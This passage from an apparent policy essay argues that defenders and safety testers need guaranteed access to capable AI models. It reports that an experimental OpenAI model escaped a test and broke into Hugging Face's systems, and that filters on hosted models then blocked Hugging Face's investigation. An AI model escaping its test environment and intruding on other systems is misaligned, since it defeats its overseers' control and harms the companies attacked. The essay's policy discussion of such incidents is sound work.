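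Defenders and scientists also need guarantees. According to preliminary accounts relayed by the Atlantic Council, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the filters on hosted models blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead.

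Biologists face a similar problem with export law. According to a Lawfare article, they might need government permission even to talk informally with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponise anthrax. People who test models for this danger have to hold such conversations.

Project Glasswing shows what guaranteed access for defenders could look like, since its partners got Mythos before the public got anything comparable. But it began with a few dozen organisations, and the June order cut off even those. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, doubts that open models help defenders enough to justify publishing dangerous abilities. His reason is that a ransomware crew can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. That is a good reason to give hospitals early access through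 an authority. The authority would have to approve them before an attack and staff an emergency line for cases like Hugging Face's, and it should not be able to cut them all off with a single letter.
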